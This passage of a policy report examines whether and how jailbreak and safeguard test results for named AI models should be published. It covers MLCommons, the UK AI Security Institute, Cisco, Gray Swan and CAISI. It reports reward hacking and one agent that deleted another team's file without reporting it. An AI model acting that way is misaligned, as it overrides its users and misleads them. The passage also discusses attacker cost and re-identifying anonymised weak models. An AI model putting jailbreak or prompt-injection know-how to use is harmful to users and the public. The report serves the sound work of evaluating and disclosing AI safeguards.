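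Earlier, in 2025, FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things and disclosed the results. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, this and its testing of GPT-5 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved the latest versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When FAR.AI repeated the persuasion test on newer models, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases, but Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. Google had lost the improvement in its next model. This supports the idea that public comparisons can get companies to act, but it also suggests that the effect of one round of publicity doesn't last, so a ranking would have to be repeated for each new model.

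There is no public evidence on whether misuse moved towards Grok or Gemini after 29 July. Outsiders could hardly tell unless SpaceXAI and Google published how many people they caught seeking help with weapons or hacking before and after that date, counted in the same way. Even then, a rise could mean that more attackers had come or that the company had become better at spotting them.

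## Results published without model names: MLCommons and the UK AI Security Institute

FAR.AI named four models and withheld the jailbreaks that worked on them. Two other bodies have tested many more models and withheld the names as well. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published jailbreak results for 39 text models in October 2025 and labelled them "De-Identified System 1" and so on. Two months later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published how long its experts took to jailbreak some leading models, without naming them.

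Anonymised results show the public how strong safeguards are in general without revealing to attackers which models are weak, but they also leave a hospital choosing a model without that information.

### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons runs a family of safety tests called AILuminate. The ordinary safety test sends a model thousands of hazardous prompts and grades its answers, and MLCommons publishes grades for every system it has tested in English and French. The jailbreak test, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced as a draft, version 0.5, in *AILuminate Security*, builds on the ordinary one:

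1. The testers send the model 1,200 hazardous prompts as written. The prompts cover twelve categories, from defamation to weapons of mass destruction, and an AI judge marks each answer as acceptable or as a violation.
2. A program rewrites every prompt with each of a set of known jailbreak techniques, and the testers send the model all the rewritten versions.
3. The same judge marks the new answers.
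4. The testers subtract the second share of acceptable answers from the first and call the difference the resilience gap.

| Models and prompts | Acceptable answers without an attack | Acceptable answers under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 text models, all prompts | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.81 |
| 39 text models, weapons of mass destruction | 79.90% | 56.38% | 23.51 |
| 39 text models, sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 |
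| 5 models that also read images, all prompts | 83.25% | 57.98% | 25.27 |

Goel and colleagues write the average fall as "19.81%", but the unit is percentage points. In relative terms, the share of acceptable answers fell by about a quarter. The share of violations, which is what an attacker cares about, almost doubled, from 20.1% to 39.9%.

MLCommons turns the scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, by comparing each model with a reference model. The grade boundaries on its results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, imply that the reference model gave violating answers to about 15.4% of prompts. A model rates Good if its share of violating answers is between 7.7% and 23.1%, Fair up to 46.3%, and Poor beyond that. Under attack, 35 of the 39 text models got a lower grade than without an attack. Twenty-nine dropped by one grade and six by two, and five of those six went from Good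 to Poor. No model rated above Good under attack.

These grades are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The test gives every technique equal weight, but an attacker would use the one that works best. Two of the techniques lowered scores far more than the rest, and all but one cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points. Among the five models that read images, one technique worked every time on one model and never on another. Goel and colleagues say they are not assessing risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Two models with the same grade could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak.

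The judge is also weak. On a test set of 921 labelled items, it passed 17.1% of violations as acceptable and flagged 29.7% of acceptable answers as violations. Goel and colleagues chose it from five candidates because it best balanced the two kinds of error. FAR.AI's judge, by comparison, wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers.

At the error rates the testers measured, the judge would flag 29.7% of the answers from a model that never gave a harmful one. Without an attack it flagged only 20.1% of all answers, so it must raise fewer false alarms on plain prompts. The testers measured the error rates on items that they had reworked with their attack techniques, so the rates may hold mainly for attacked prompts. In that case, the share of answers that the judge flags under attack would be 0.297 plus 0.532 times the true share of violations, and the 39.9% it flagged would correspond to a true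 share of about 19%. Some of the 20-point fall may therefore come from the judge raising more false alarms under attack. The comparison with a reference model would not correct for this, because MLCommons uses the same grade boundaries with and without attacks.

### Why MLCommons withheld the names and the attacks

MLCommons's policy for benchmarks still in development is to test only open-weight models and report the results anonymously. Goel and colleagues explain that a 0.5 release is meant to check whether a test produces a useful signal, and that rankings can wait for version 1.0. MLCommons says the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and few companies would accept a public grade from such a judge.

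Anonymity also reduced the work involved. The team took its candidates from the top 100 open-weight models on the public LMSys Arena ranking as of 28 August 2025 and tested as many as it could. It did not spend engineering time ensuring that each model ran correctly in the benchmark, and it skipped any that failed. Goel and colleagues did not see this as a problem, because nobody would know which model was which. A named ranking would have needed much more care, and the draft might not have come out in 2025.

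None of these reasons concerns attackers. The names would have been almost no use to an attacker looking for the weakest model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off its other safeguards. Withholding the names mainly protected developers from bad grades on an unfinished test.

Goel and colleagues are following coordinated disclosure, for which the usual waiting period in computer security is 30, 60 or 90 days, and are describing their attacks privately to the owners of the models they tested. They are keeping the attacks secret at least partly to avoid helping malicious people before anyone has built a defence. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, since a developer can improve its next release but cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

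They also refuse to name the papers they took the attacks from, because doing so could compromise the benchmark's integrity. They describe the attacks as already public and widely known, so this secrecy does little to hinder a capable attacker. Its main effect is to stop developers from training a model on the test. MLCommons holds back half of the prompts in its ordinary safety test for the same reason.

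When MLCommons released the 0.5 draft of its jailbreak benchmark, it planned to finish version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with improvements including public leaderboards that named the models. In February 2026 it instead released version 0.7, a method for sorting jailbreaks by how they work. Version 0.7 contains no results for any model, and MLCommons states that it is not a benchmark release. In June 2026 MLCommons was still offering the 0.5 draft, with anonymised results, as its jailbreak test, and version 1.0 does not appear to have come out since.

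MLCommons does not seem to have explained the delay. The cause may be technical, since one lesson it drew from version 0.7 was that a judge can be accurate overall but unreliable on particular kinds of attack. Alternatively, its member companies may not want their jailbreak grades made public, though they already accept named grades on the ordinary safety test, which is some evidence against this.

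### Rules for quoting a grade

The marketing argument against publication holds that companies will quote whichever comparison flatters them. MLCommons has tried to prevent this with rules for anyone who mentions its results. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*:

- A company may state a model's top-level grade only if MLCommons has published it. It must also give the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, and the date on which it looked up the grade.
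- Nobody may compare an AILuminate grade with a score from another organisation's benchmark. Two AILuminate grades are comparable only if they come from the same version in the same language.
- Nobody may imply that MLCommons endorses a company or product.
- Publishing any unofficial result, including one from the practice tests or the public demonstration prompts, is "strictly prohibited".

Somebody who combines several grades into one score must cite each grade, explain the method and not present the total as an official result.

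The rules deal well with several of the misleading claims that section 1 warned about. A developer can't advertise the best of twenty practice runs, or compare its grade from version 1.0 with a rival's grade from a later, harder version. The ban on outside comparisons is cruder, but it does stop a company from claiming that a "Very Good" from MLCommons beats a rival's 0.85 on some other scale.

Companies can still quote results selectively. A company whose model has a good AILuminate grade and a very poor score elsewhere can advertise the grade and not mention the score. It only has to give the top-level grade, so it can also leave out the category in which the model did worst.

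The rules apply to critics as well as advertisers. A university researcher who runs the public practice prompts on a named model and finds that it answers half of them is not allowed to publish that as an AILuminate result. A journalist is not allowed to point out that a model with a good grade did badly on HarmBench, the jailbreak test from Stanford's suite, if that counts as comparing the two. The guidelines rest partly on MLCommons' trademark, and it is unclear how far they could be enforced against someone who never agreed to them. That uncertainty may still deter cautious researchers and newspapers from publishing.

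The effect is strongest for jailbreaks. MLCommons has published no jailbreak grade for any named model, and nobody else may publish one using its prompts. These rules are meant to prevent misleading claims about jailbreak resistance, but for now they also stop a developer from truthfully saying that its model was among the four that kept their grade, or a customer from reporting that a model failed a private test.

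### The Institute's trends report

AISI (2024) published its first results in May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. They covered five models from major developers, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even without a dedicated attempt to get round their safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers did not know which models the Institute had tested or whether they were the latest versions.

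After that, the UK AI Security Institute shared results mainly within government and with the AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It changed course in December 2025 because it thought the public needed "accessible, data-driven insights" into a fast-moving technology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing and more than 30 systems.

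The report confirms that the Institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. It also says the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, something FAR.AI did not check.

Davies, who leads the Institute's jailbreak testing, reported the times of ten minutes and seven hours for two systems released six months apart. The first was broken with a publicly known attack that unlocked answers about biological misuse, while the second required a new attack. The Institute puts the difference at about 40-fold and expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

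Without names, outsiders can't tell what the 40-fold increase measures. If one developer made both systems, it shows how much that developer improved in six months. If two developers made them, it may mostly reflect a difference in how careful they were. Davies has said that the latest models from different providers took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours, so models from the same period can differ tenfold. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, took the more favourable reading and described a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The trends report itself refers only to two leading systems.

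The Institute acknowledges that the figure also depends on which two systems and which subject it picked. Biology is among the best-defended subjects. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some recent systems. The Institute used data from a public attack competition to check whether more capable models are harder to break. A model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute concludes that safeguards get stronger mostly because companies put effort into them.

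That conclusion is useful without names, but it also implies that a weak result reflects a company's decisions, which is a reason to want to know which company it was.

### Why the Institute aggregates

The Institute says it wanted to show broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", which gives little reason for leaving out the names. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency, public understanding and trust as reasons for publishing, but doesn't explain why naming models would harm them. The Institute mentions misuse, but as its reason for withholding the details of high-risk tests.

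Two other considerations probably matter. The Institute sometimes tests a model before release, or with safeguards different from those on the public version, so a named figure could describe a version that the public cannot use. The Institute also has no regulatory power and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. A company that expected to come last in a government league table might stop doing so. The Institute does not make this second argument in the report, but it would apply to any tester that relies on voluntary access.

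The Institute could test models without anyone's permission, as FAR.AI did, but it would then lose early access and the chance to have weaknesses fixed before release.

### Named models in 2026

The Institute has also published results that name the models. It published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In 2026 it published evaluations on its blog of Claude Mythos Preview in April, GPT-5.5 shortly afterwards, the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Most of these cover what a model can do, or does without being asked, and do not measure how well its safeguards hold.

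GPT-5.5 is the exception, because its result was published with the model's name. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version worked.

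*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes four of the Institute's experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The New York Times agreed to withhold that chatbot's name "for safety reasons", but the article names OpenAI's newest ChatGPT when it reports that the team got hacking tips out of it in about six hours.

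Perhaps the Institute names a model once its developer has had a chance to respond, or is more careful about biology than about hacking. Either rule would be sensible, but the Institute does not seem to have published one. The article also reports that the Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. Readers learn that these models failed, but for most of them they get no figure showing how badly.

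GPT-5.5's six hours is for hacking and the unnamed system's seven hours in the trends report is for biology, so these figures aren't comparable either. The Institute has not published a rival's time on the same requests.

### What anonymity hides from attackers

The attacker calculation for FAR.AI's ranking gives a rough idea of what withholding model names achieves. An attacker who knew which model was weakest would expect to spend $58, compared with about $191 for a systematic attacker without that knowledge and about $7,200 for one who stuck to a single model.

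If the stubborn attacker learns from an anonymised report that some leading systems fall to basic jailbreaks while others take experts many hours, the obvious lesson is to try another model when the first one resists. Spreading the effort across models lowers the attacker's expected cost to $191, which is 98% of the saving that publishing the names would have brought. A systematic attacker learns nothing from the anonymised report and still has to pay the extra $133.

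Anonymity protects more if companies catch people who try, because an attacker without names can't avoid the companies most likely to notice.

All of this protection depends on the names staying secret. A patient person could probably identify several of the models MLCommons tested. The 1,200 starting prompts are public, nearly all the candidates come from a public list of 100 models, and the results page shows each anonymous system's score with and without attacks. Running the prompts on all 100 models would take 120,000 requests, far fewer than the two million that FAR.AI avoided with its filter. The scores would not match exactly without MLCommons' own judge, but models at the top and bottom of the table would be easier to identify than those in the middle. MLCommons' guidelines would forbid a researcher to publish the matches, but this would not hinder an attacker, who would have no wish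 to publish them.

It is harder to guess which systems the Institute tested, because it gives only a few numbers and wide ranges of dates. There are two clues to the system that took seven hours to break, though neither is proof. Just before the comparison, the trends report credits recent progress to several companies' added layers of protection, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods as examples. In his talk, Davies named the same two companies as recent partners. The system that was broken in ten minutes could have come from almost any leading developer. So in this case anonymity protects the weak system better than the strong one, in line with the weakest-model argument, but it also makes the developer with the most to answer for the hardest to identify.

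### Who can act on an unnamed result

The companies can, because the testers tell them privately. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Davies told the New York Times that the companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. Publishing a model's name does not help repair a particular weakness unless the company would otherwise ignore it.

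Governments with access to the full results can act too. The UK factsheet says that findings go to national security partners and international counterparts as well as to companies. Legislators without that access can still use the general pattern. If anyone can find jailbreaks for some recent systems, while others take experts hours to jailbreak, then better safeguards are achievable and a legal minimum would be reasonable. But without model names, legislators can't summon the company whose model was jailbroken in ten minutes to explain why.

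Results published without model names help customers least. A hospital choosing among the models MLCommons tested learns that any given one had about a 90% chance of losing a grade under attack, which doesn't help it choose. It might reasonably add its own filters whichever model it picks.

Goel and colleagues also point out that companies that fix jailbreaks quickly have no way to show this to buyers. Without good independent measurement, they argue, the most secure companies have little incentive to keep improving. This is an argument for naming models, though their paper names none. A reader who sees in an anonymous table that 35 of 39 models got worse will also probably think less of all 39.

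The case for withholding model names weakens over time. When the Institute published its colour-coded results in May 2024, naming the Red model might have sent attackers to it. If the developer has since withdrawn that model, its name would no longer help attackers, but it would still let researchers check the developer's later claims of progress. The Institute does not appear to have named any of the five models.

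## Named comparisons by companies and governments with a stake in the result

The UK AI Security Institute avoids ranking developers, but several organisations that gain from rankings publish them. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems. Gray Swan writes tests with a company whose models it ranks. AI developers compare their own models with rivals', and the US government, which wants American AI to stay ahead of China's, compares the two countries' models. According to the marketing argument, comparisons like these will mislead customers. Some do, but the cause could be publication itself or a flaw in the comparison that the publisher could have fixed.

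### How Cisco's ranking changes with the test

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study from May 2026, compares 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco attacked each model in two ways. In the single-turn test, the attacker sent one prompt and got one reply. Each model received 2,006 of these prompts, 30,090 in all. In the multi-turn test, the attacker continued the conversation and adapted to the model's replies. Cisco made 6,986 of these attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table shows attack success rates for nine of the 15 models.

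| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

In Cisco's tests of 15 leading models, GPT-5.4 looked almost as hard to jailbreak as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often in conversation. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did worse than 11 of the other 14 models on single prompts and better than all of them in conversation. Amazon could truthfully advertise Nova 2 Lite as the safest of the 15 models in the multi-turn test, and Anthropic could say the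 same of Claude Opus 4.5 in the single-turn test.

Nova's rates probably fell when attackers could send many messages because the two tests used different attacks. The drop can't mean that the models get safer the longer someone attacks them, since an attacker who can send many messages can always start with one of the single prompts. If both tests had used the same requests and attacks, the rate for many messages would have been at least as high. A cautious buyer should therefore judge each model by the worse of its two rates, which is 34% for Nova 2 Lite, 25% for GPT-5.4, and 16% or lower for every Claude model tested.

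Some of the differences in the ranking may also be due to chance. Cisco made about 466 multi-turn attacks on each model, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way for a rate near 12%. Six models scored between 11.2% and 13.5%. Even the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The real margins are probably wider, because Cisco made nearly five attacks per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. Conley and Chang report a margin of error for every model, warn readers about small differences and say that a new run could change the order.

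The bottom of the table is more reliable. Cisco sorted its multi-turn attacks into five families, and in each family the gap between the most and least exposed model was at least 79 points. Grok without reasoning did badly against all five. FAR.AI, using different attacks on newer models, also found Grok and Gemini the easiest to jailbreak of the four it tested. Agreement between two testers with different methods and interests is more convincing than one tester's result, and a buyer who read only the broad groups in either report would not be badly misled.

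### One setting on one model

Cisco's table lists Grok 4.1 Fast twice because customers can turn its reasoning on or off. Reasoning lets a model work through a request before answering. Turning it on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%. A rival could accurately quote the first figure and xAI the second. According to Help Net Security, reasoning is off by default, so customers who never change the setting get the weaker version.

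Cisco tested only one of the models in two settings, so its figures don't show how much the others' scores would change. Conley and Chang want developers to document how such settings affect safety, as they already document capability. That would solve this problem if testers also published the setting beside the score. Without the setting, customers can't tell whether a published figure describes the product they are buying.

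### Does Cisco's interest affect its figures?

Cisco, like F5, has an interest in making AI models look insecure. Its researchers chose prompts partly because they had high success rates, and they tested the models without the filters and instructions that customers often add. They acknowledge both choices, which push the success rates up. They also took the verdicts on which attacks had worked from an earlier stage of Cisco's research without checking them again, and they give no error rate for those verdicts. Errors in them could push the figures either way.

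But these choices raise the rates for every model, and a company selling protection has no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic's results to Google's. Cisco's interest is therefore a better reason to doubt how high the figures are than to doubt how the models rank. Chang also told Help Net Security that added filters reduce the risk without eliminating it, a modest claim for a company that sells AI security.

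The subject matter of the tests is a bigger problem for buyers. In the single-turn test, models under attack most often produced hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A school might care about profanity, while a hospital would worry more about hacking. Cisco can't give them separate multi-turn rankings, because it made only about five attacks per model in most categories. Conley and Chang acknowledge this and advise readers to treat the results for each category as a guide to further testing.

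Publishing did not cause these faults. If Cisco had released only the single-turn figures, GPT-5.4 would have looked about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, and if it had released nothing, buyers would have been left with older single-prompt benchmarks. Conley and Chang cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. A developer can therefore advertise a better safety score that comes mostly from its model being more capable. Ren and colleagues found a much weaker link to capability in tests where the attacks adapt to the model.

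Publishing results from two tests lets advertisers choose which number to quote. MLCommons' messaging rules are meant to control such selective quotation, but Cisco's report contains nothing similar. A simple remedy would be to ask anyone who quotes one rate to quote the other beside it.

### What Gray Swan's tracker measures

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It covers several dangers that are easy to confuse. Three of them, with figures from Gray Swan's site and from reports by iAfrica and Fakti, are:

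| Danger | What Gray Swan reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a user seeks help with chemical or biological weapons | Chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt | Chemical: GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. Biological: Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
| Prompt injection: an outsider hides instructions in material that the AI reads | Chance that the model gives in within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
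| Reward hacking: the AI cheats on a task that a user has given it | Share of runs in which it cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

Only the first row concerns jailbreaks. Reward hacking doesn't involve an attacker. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That is worrying, but it is irrelevant to whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent.

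News coverage blurred the difference. Faisal describes the tracker as a ranking of how often models' agents cheat, which only one of its 17 benchmarks measures. iAfrica gives figures for cheating and prompt injection but covers chemical and biological misuse in one sentence with no numbers. Someone who read only these articles would learn that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats a lot and that Gemini 4 resists hidden instructions well, and might judge Google's safeguards against weapons by either result. A company's models can differ widely even on one test, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

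This supports the claim in the marketing argument that readers will treat a narrow score as a general verdict. Gray Swan can't control what journalists write, but it could make confusion less likely by keeping separate rankings for misuse, outside attacks and the model's own misbehaviour.

The number of attempts can mislead readers too. Gray Swan's misuse figures describe one attempt, and its prompt-injection figures describe 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. For chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% would become about 19%, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% would become about 59%. These estimates are probably too high, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. Still, a gap of four points after one attempt could grow to tens of points for a persistent attacker, and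 the company with the weaker model would rather quote the smaller gap. Publishing success rates after one, 15 and 100 attempts would remove the temptation to quote only the most favorable figure.

### Who pays for the tracker

According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. However, Fakti reports that Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia releases its own models and appears in the ranking, and it also makes the chips that most AI companies use.

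Despite the partnership, Nvidia did badly on prompt injection, where its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model. iAfrica also lists Nvidia's open-weight models among the worst for reward hacking. This is some evidence that Gray Swan reports what it finds, but it is limited because it isn't clear whether Nvidia helped to design the prompt-injection test. The 12 joint benchmarks cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and how people interact with AI. If the prompt-injection test isn't one of them, Nvidia's poor result on it is little evidence about those 12.

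Like MLCommons, Gray Swan keeps test items private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't check the items, and a partner that helped write them may know more about them than its competitors do. Nick Winter, a senior vice president at Gray Swan, told Fakti that the field needs evidence that people can verify and challenge. To meet that standard, Gray Swan could disclose which benchmarks each partner worked on and let an outside auditor who sells nothing to the developers inspect the private items.

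Gray Swan is also connected to OpenAI through its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. OpenAI's model has the lowest reward-hacking rate in the tracker, but Google's models came first on prompt injection, so there is no sign of consistent favouritism. Readers still need to know about the connection to judge that for themselves.

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Such a race depends on developers believing the scores are fair. A developer that comes last will look for a reason to doubt them, and undisclosed ties would provide one.

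### Developers who compare themselves with rivals

A developer's interest in the result is more obvious. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of how often prompt injection worked on the new model and on rivals' models, and claimed that Opus 4.5 was the hardest to trick. Gray Swan, not Anthropic, developed and ran the test.

A later contest led to the same conclusion. Gray Swan reported in March 2026 that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. An attack counted as successful only if the AI agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Gray Swan ran both tests, so the contest isn't fully independent confirmation, but it suggests Anthropic's claim was accurate when it was made.

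By December, Google's newer models were ahead of Anthropic's in the tracker's prompt-injection test. An advertisement that still described Opus 4.5 as the hardest model to trick would have been false, even though the chart behind it had been accurate. A buyer could also easily have mistaken Anthropic's claim, which concerned hidden instructions, for a claim about jailbreaks. A date and a plain statement of what the test covered would deal with both problems.

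Comparisons between developers' own reports are harder to fix. In spring 2026 VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures about prompt injection and found that no two matched. On 28 May Anthropic published a 244-page document with results for four different ways of using its model as an agent. OpenAI gave results for only one, Google moved the subject into a separate safety framework, and Meta published no such document for its closed model. Anthropic reported that attacks on its newest model in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time before safeguards were applied.

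That was the highest figure that any of the four published. The comparison shows that Anthropic disclosed the most, but a hurried reader would conclude that its model is the least secure. VentureBeat draws the correct conclusion and treats the number as the one solid fact in the comparison. Publication does cause this kind of unfairness to the company that behaved best, and if buyers draw the wrong conclusion, companies will learn to publish less.

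Anthropic could avoid the problem by saying nothing, but that would leave buyers worse off. It would be better for one tester to run the same test on all four companies, so that no company's figure stands alone. The table should also list any companies that refused to take part and mark them as having refused, because readers tend to treat a blank as neutral.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another approach in August 2025, when each published tests of the other's models. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did worse on its jailbreak tests than its own o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. Both findings favoured the company doing the testing, but each company also published results that favoured its rival. Anthropic,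 for example, judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall.

Two companies that test each other have a reason to be fair, because both will publish their results, but they also have an incentive to be polite. The exercise covered only these two companies. They tested models with some safeguards relaxed, so the results don't show how hard it was to jailbreak either company's product.

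### The US government's comparison with DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as the US models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges for the tests with public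 jailbreaks of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models.

CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, but public reactions to the study generalised more widely. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert", meaning models from the People's Republic of China. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) also generalised to Chinese models in its headline.

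Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called CAISI's study a political hit piece that served American industry. Hartford objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks that nobody else could reproduce and hadn't tested other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral. He argued that a fuller comparison would have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards. Hartford discloses that he makes AI models with the refusals removed, so he also has a stake in the result.

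He accepts the main finding, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than the US models, but objects to the choice of comparison and to what officials said about it. He also wrongly suggests that CAISI tested no other open models. It tested gpt-oss, which his own essay describes as very easy to jailbreak. If gpt-oss was among the US models that complied with only 5–12% of requests, CAISI's result would be evidence against his explanation. NIST's announcement doesn't give separate figures for the four US models, so readers can't tell whether it was.

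Later evidence supports Hartford on the broader point. Help Net Security reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2, a French model. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, Nvidia's American open-weight model did worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These tests measure different things, but neither fits the idea that weak safeguards are a Chinese problem. CAISI's comparison couldn't separate the effect of nationality from that of openness, because all the DeepSeek models were open-weight and most of the US models were closed.

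The test conditions probably also widened the gap. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models on its own machines instead of using the companies' services. CAISI could do this only with models whose weights it could download, which excludes GPT-5 and Opus 4. It therefore compared DeepSeek's bare models partly with hosted products, which their developers can surround with filters. NIST's announcement doesn't mention this difference and gives no margin of error. No plausible margin would close a gap between 94% and 8%. But a company choosing a model needs to know whether DeepSeek's weakness lies in the model or in the missing filters, because it could add filters itself.

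The study was still worth publishing. NIST says downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and the companies downloading them had good reason to want the figure. The faults were the narrow choice of models, the missing conditions and Lutnick's use of a result about one developer to discredit a whole country's industry. CAISI's researchers could have prevented the first two.

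### What CAISI did differently in 2026

By the following summer CAISI was publishing much better comparisons. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the safeguards of a Chinese open-weight model as mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent built on it. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

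This time CAISI stated the conditions. It tested the US models with the filters that the public gets and the Chinese models without added filters, as they come when downloaded. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison still isn't like for like, but readers can now tell that the result applies to a hospital running GLM-5.2 on its own computers and may not apply to someone using Z.ai's website.

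CAISI also shows error bars in most of its charts. These matter because CAISI used only 30 hacking requests, and a model that refused all 30 could still comply with up to about 10% of similar requests.

CAISI prints the developer's claims beside its own findings, which works as a limited right of reply. It quotes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's capability lay between two recent Claude models, and explains that the model did significantly worse than an older Claude on a software test that CAISI had built and that had not leaked into training data. CAISI lists no safeguard claims from Z.ai because Z.ai had published none. Cisco's report contains no responses from the five developers it ranks. FAR.AI let developers correct factual errors before publication, which is a better system than either, as long as the developers can't also veto the result.

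On the tests that DeepSeek had reported, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind. CAISI says it committed to its tests beforehand rather than choosing them based on the results. Readers have only CAISI's word for this, but publishing the list before running the tests would let them check. These tests measured capability, but the same commitment would help in comparing safeguards, where a tester could easily leave out a jailbreak that makes its own company's or country's models look bad.

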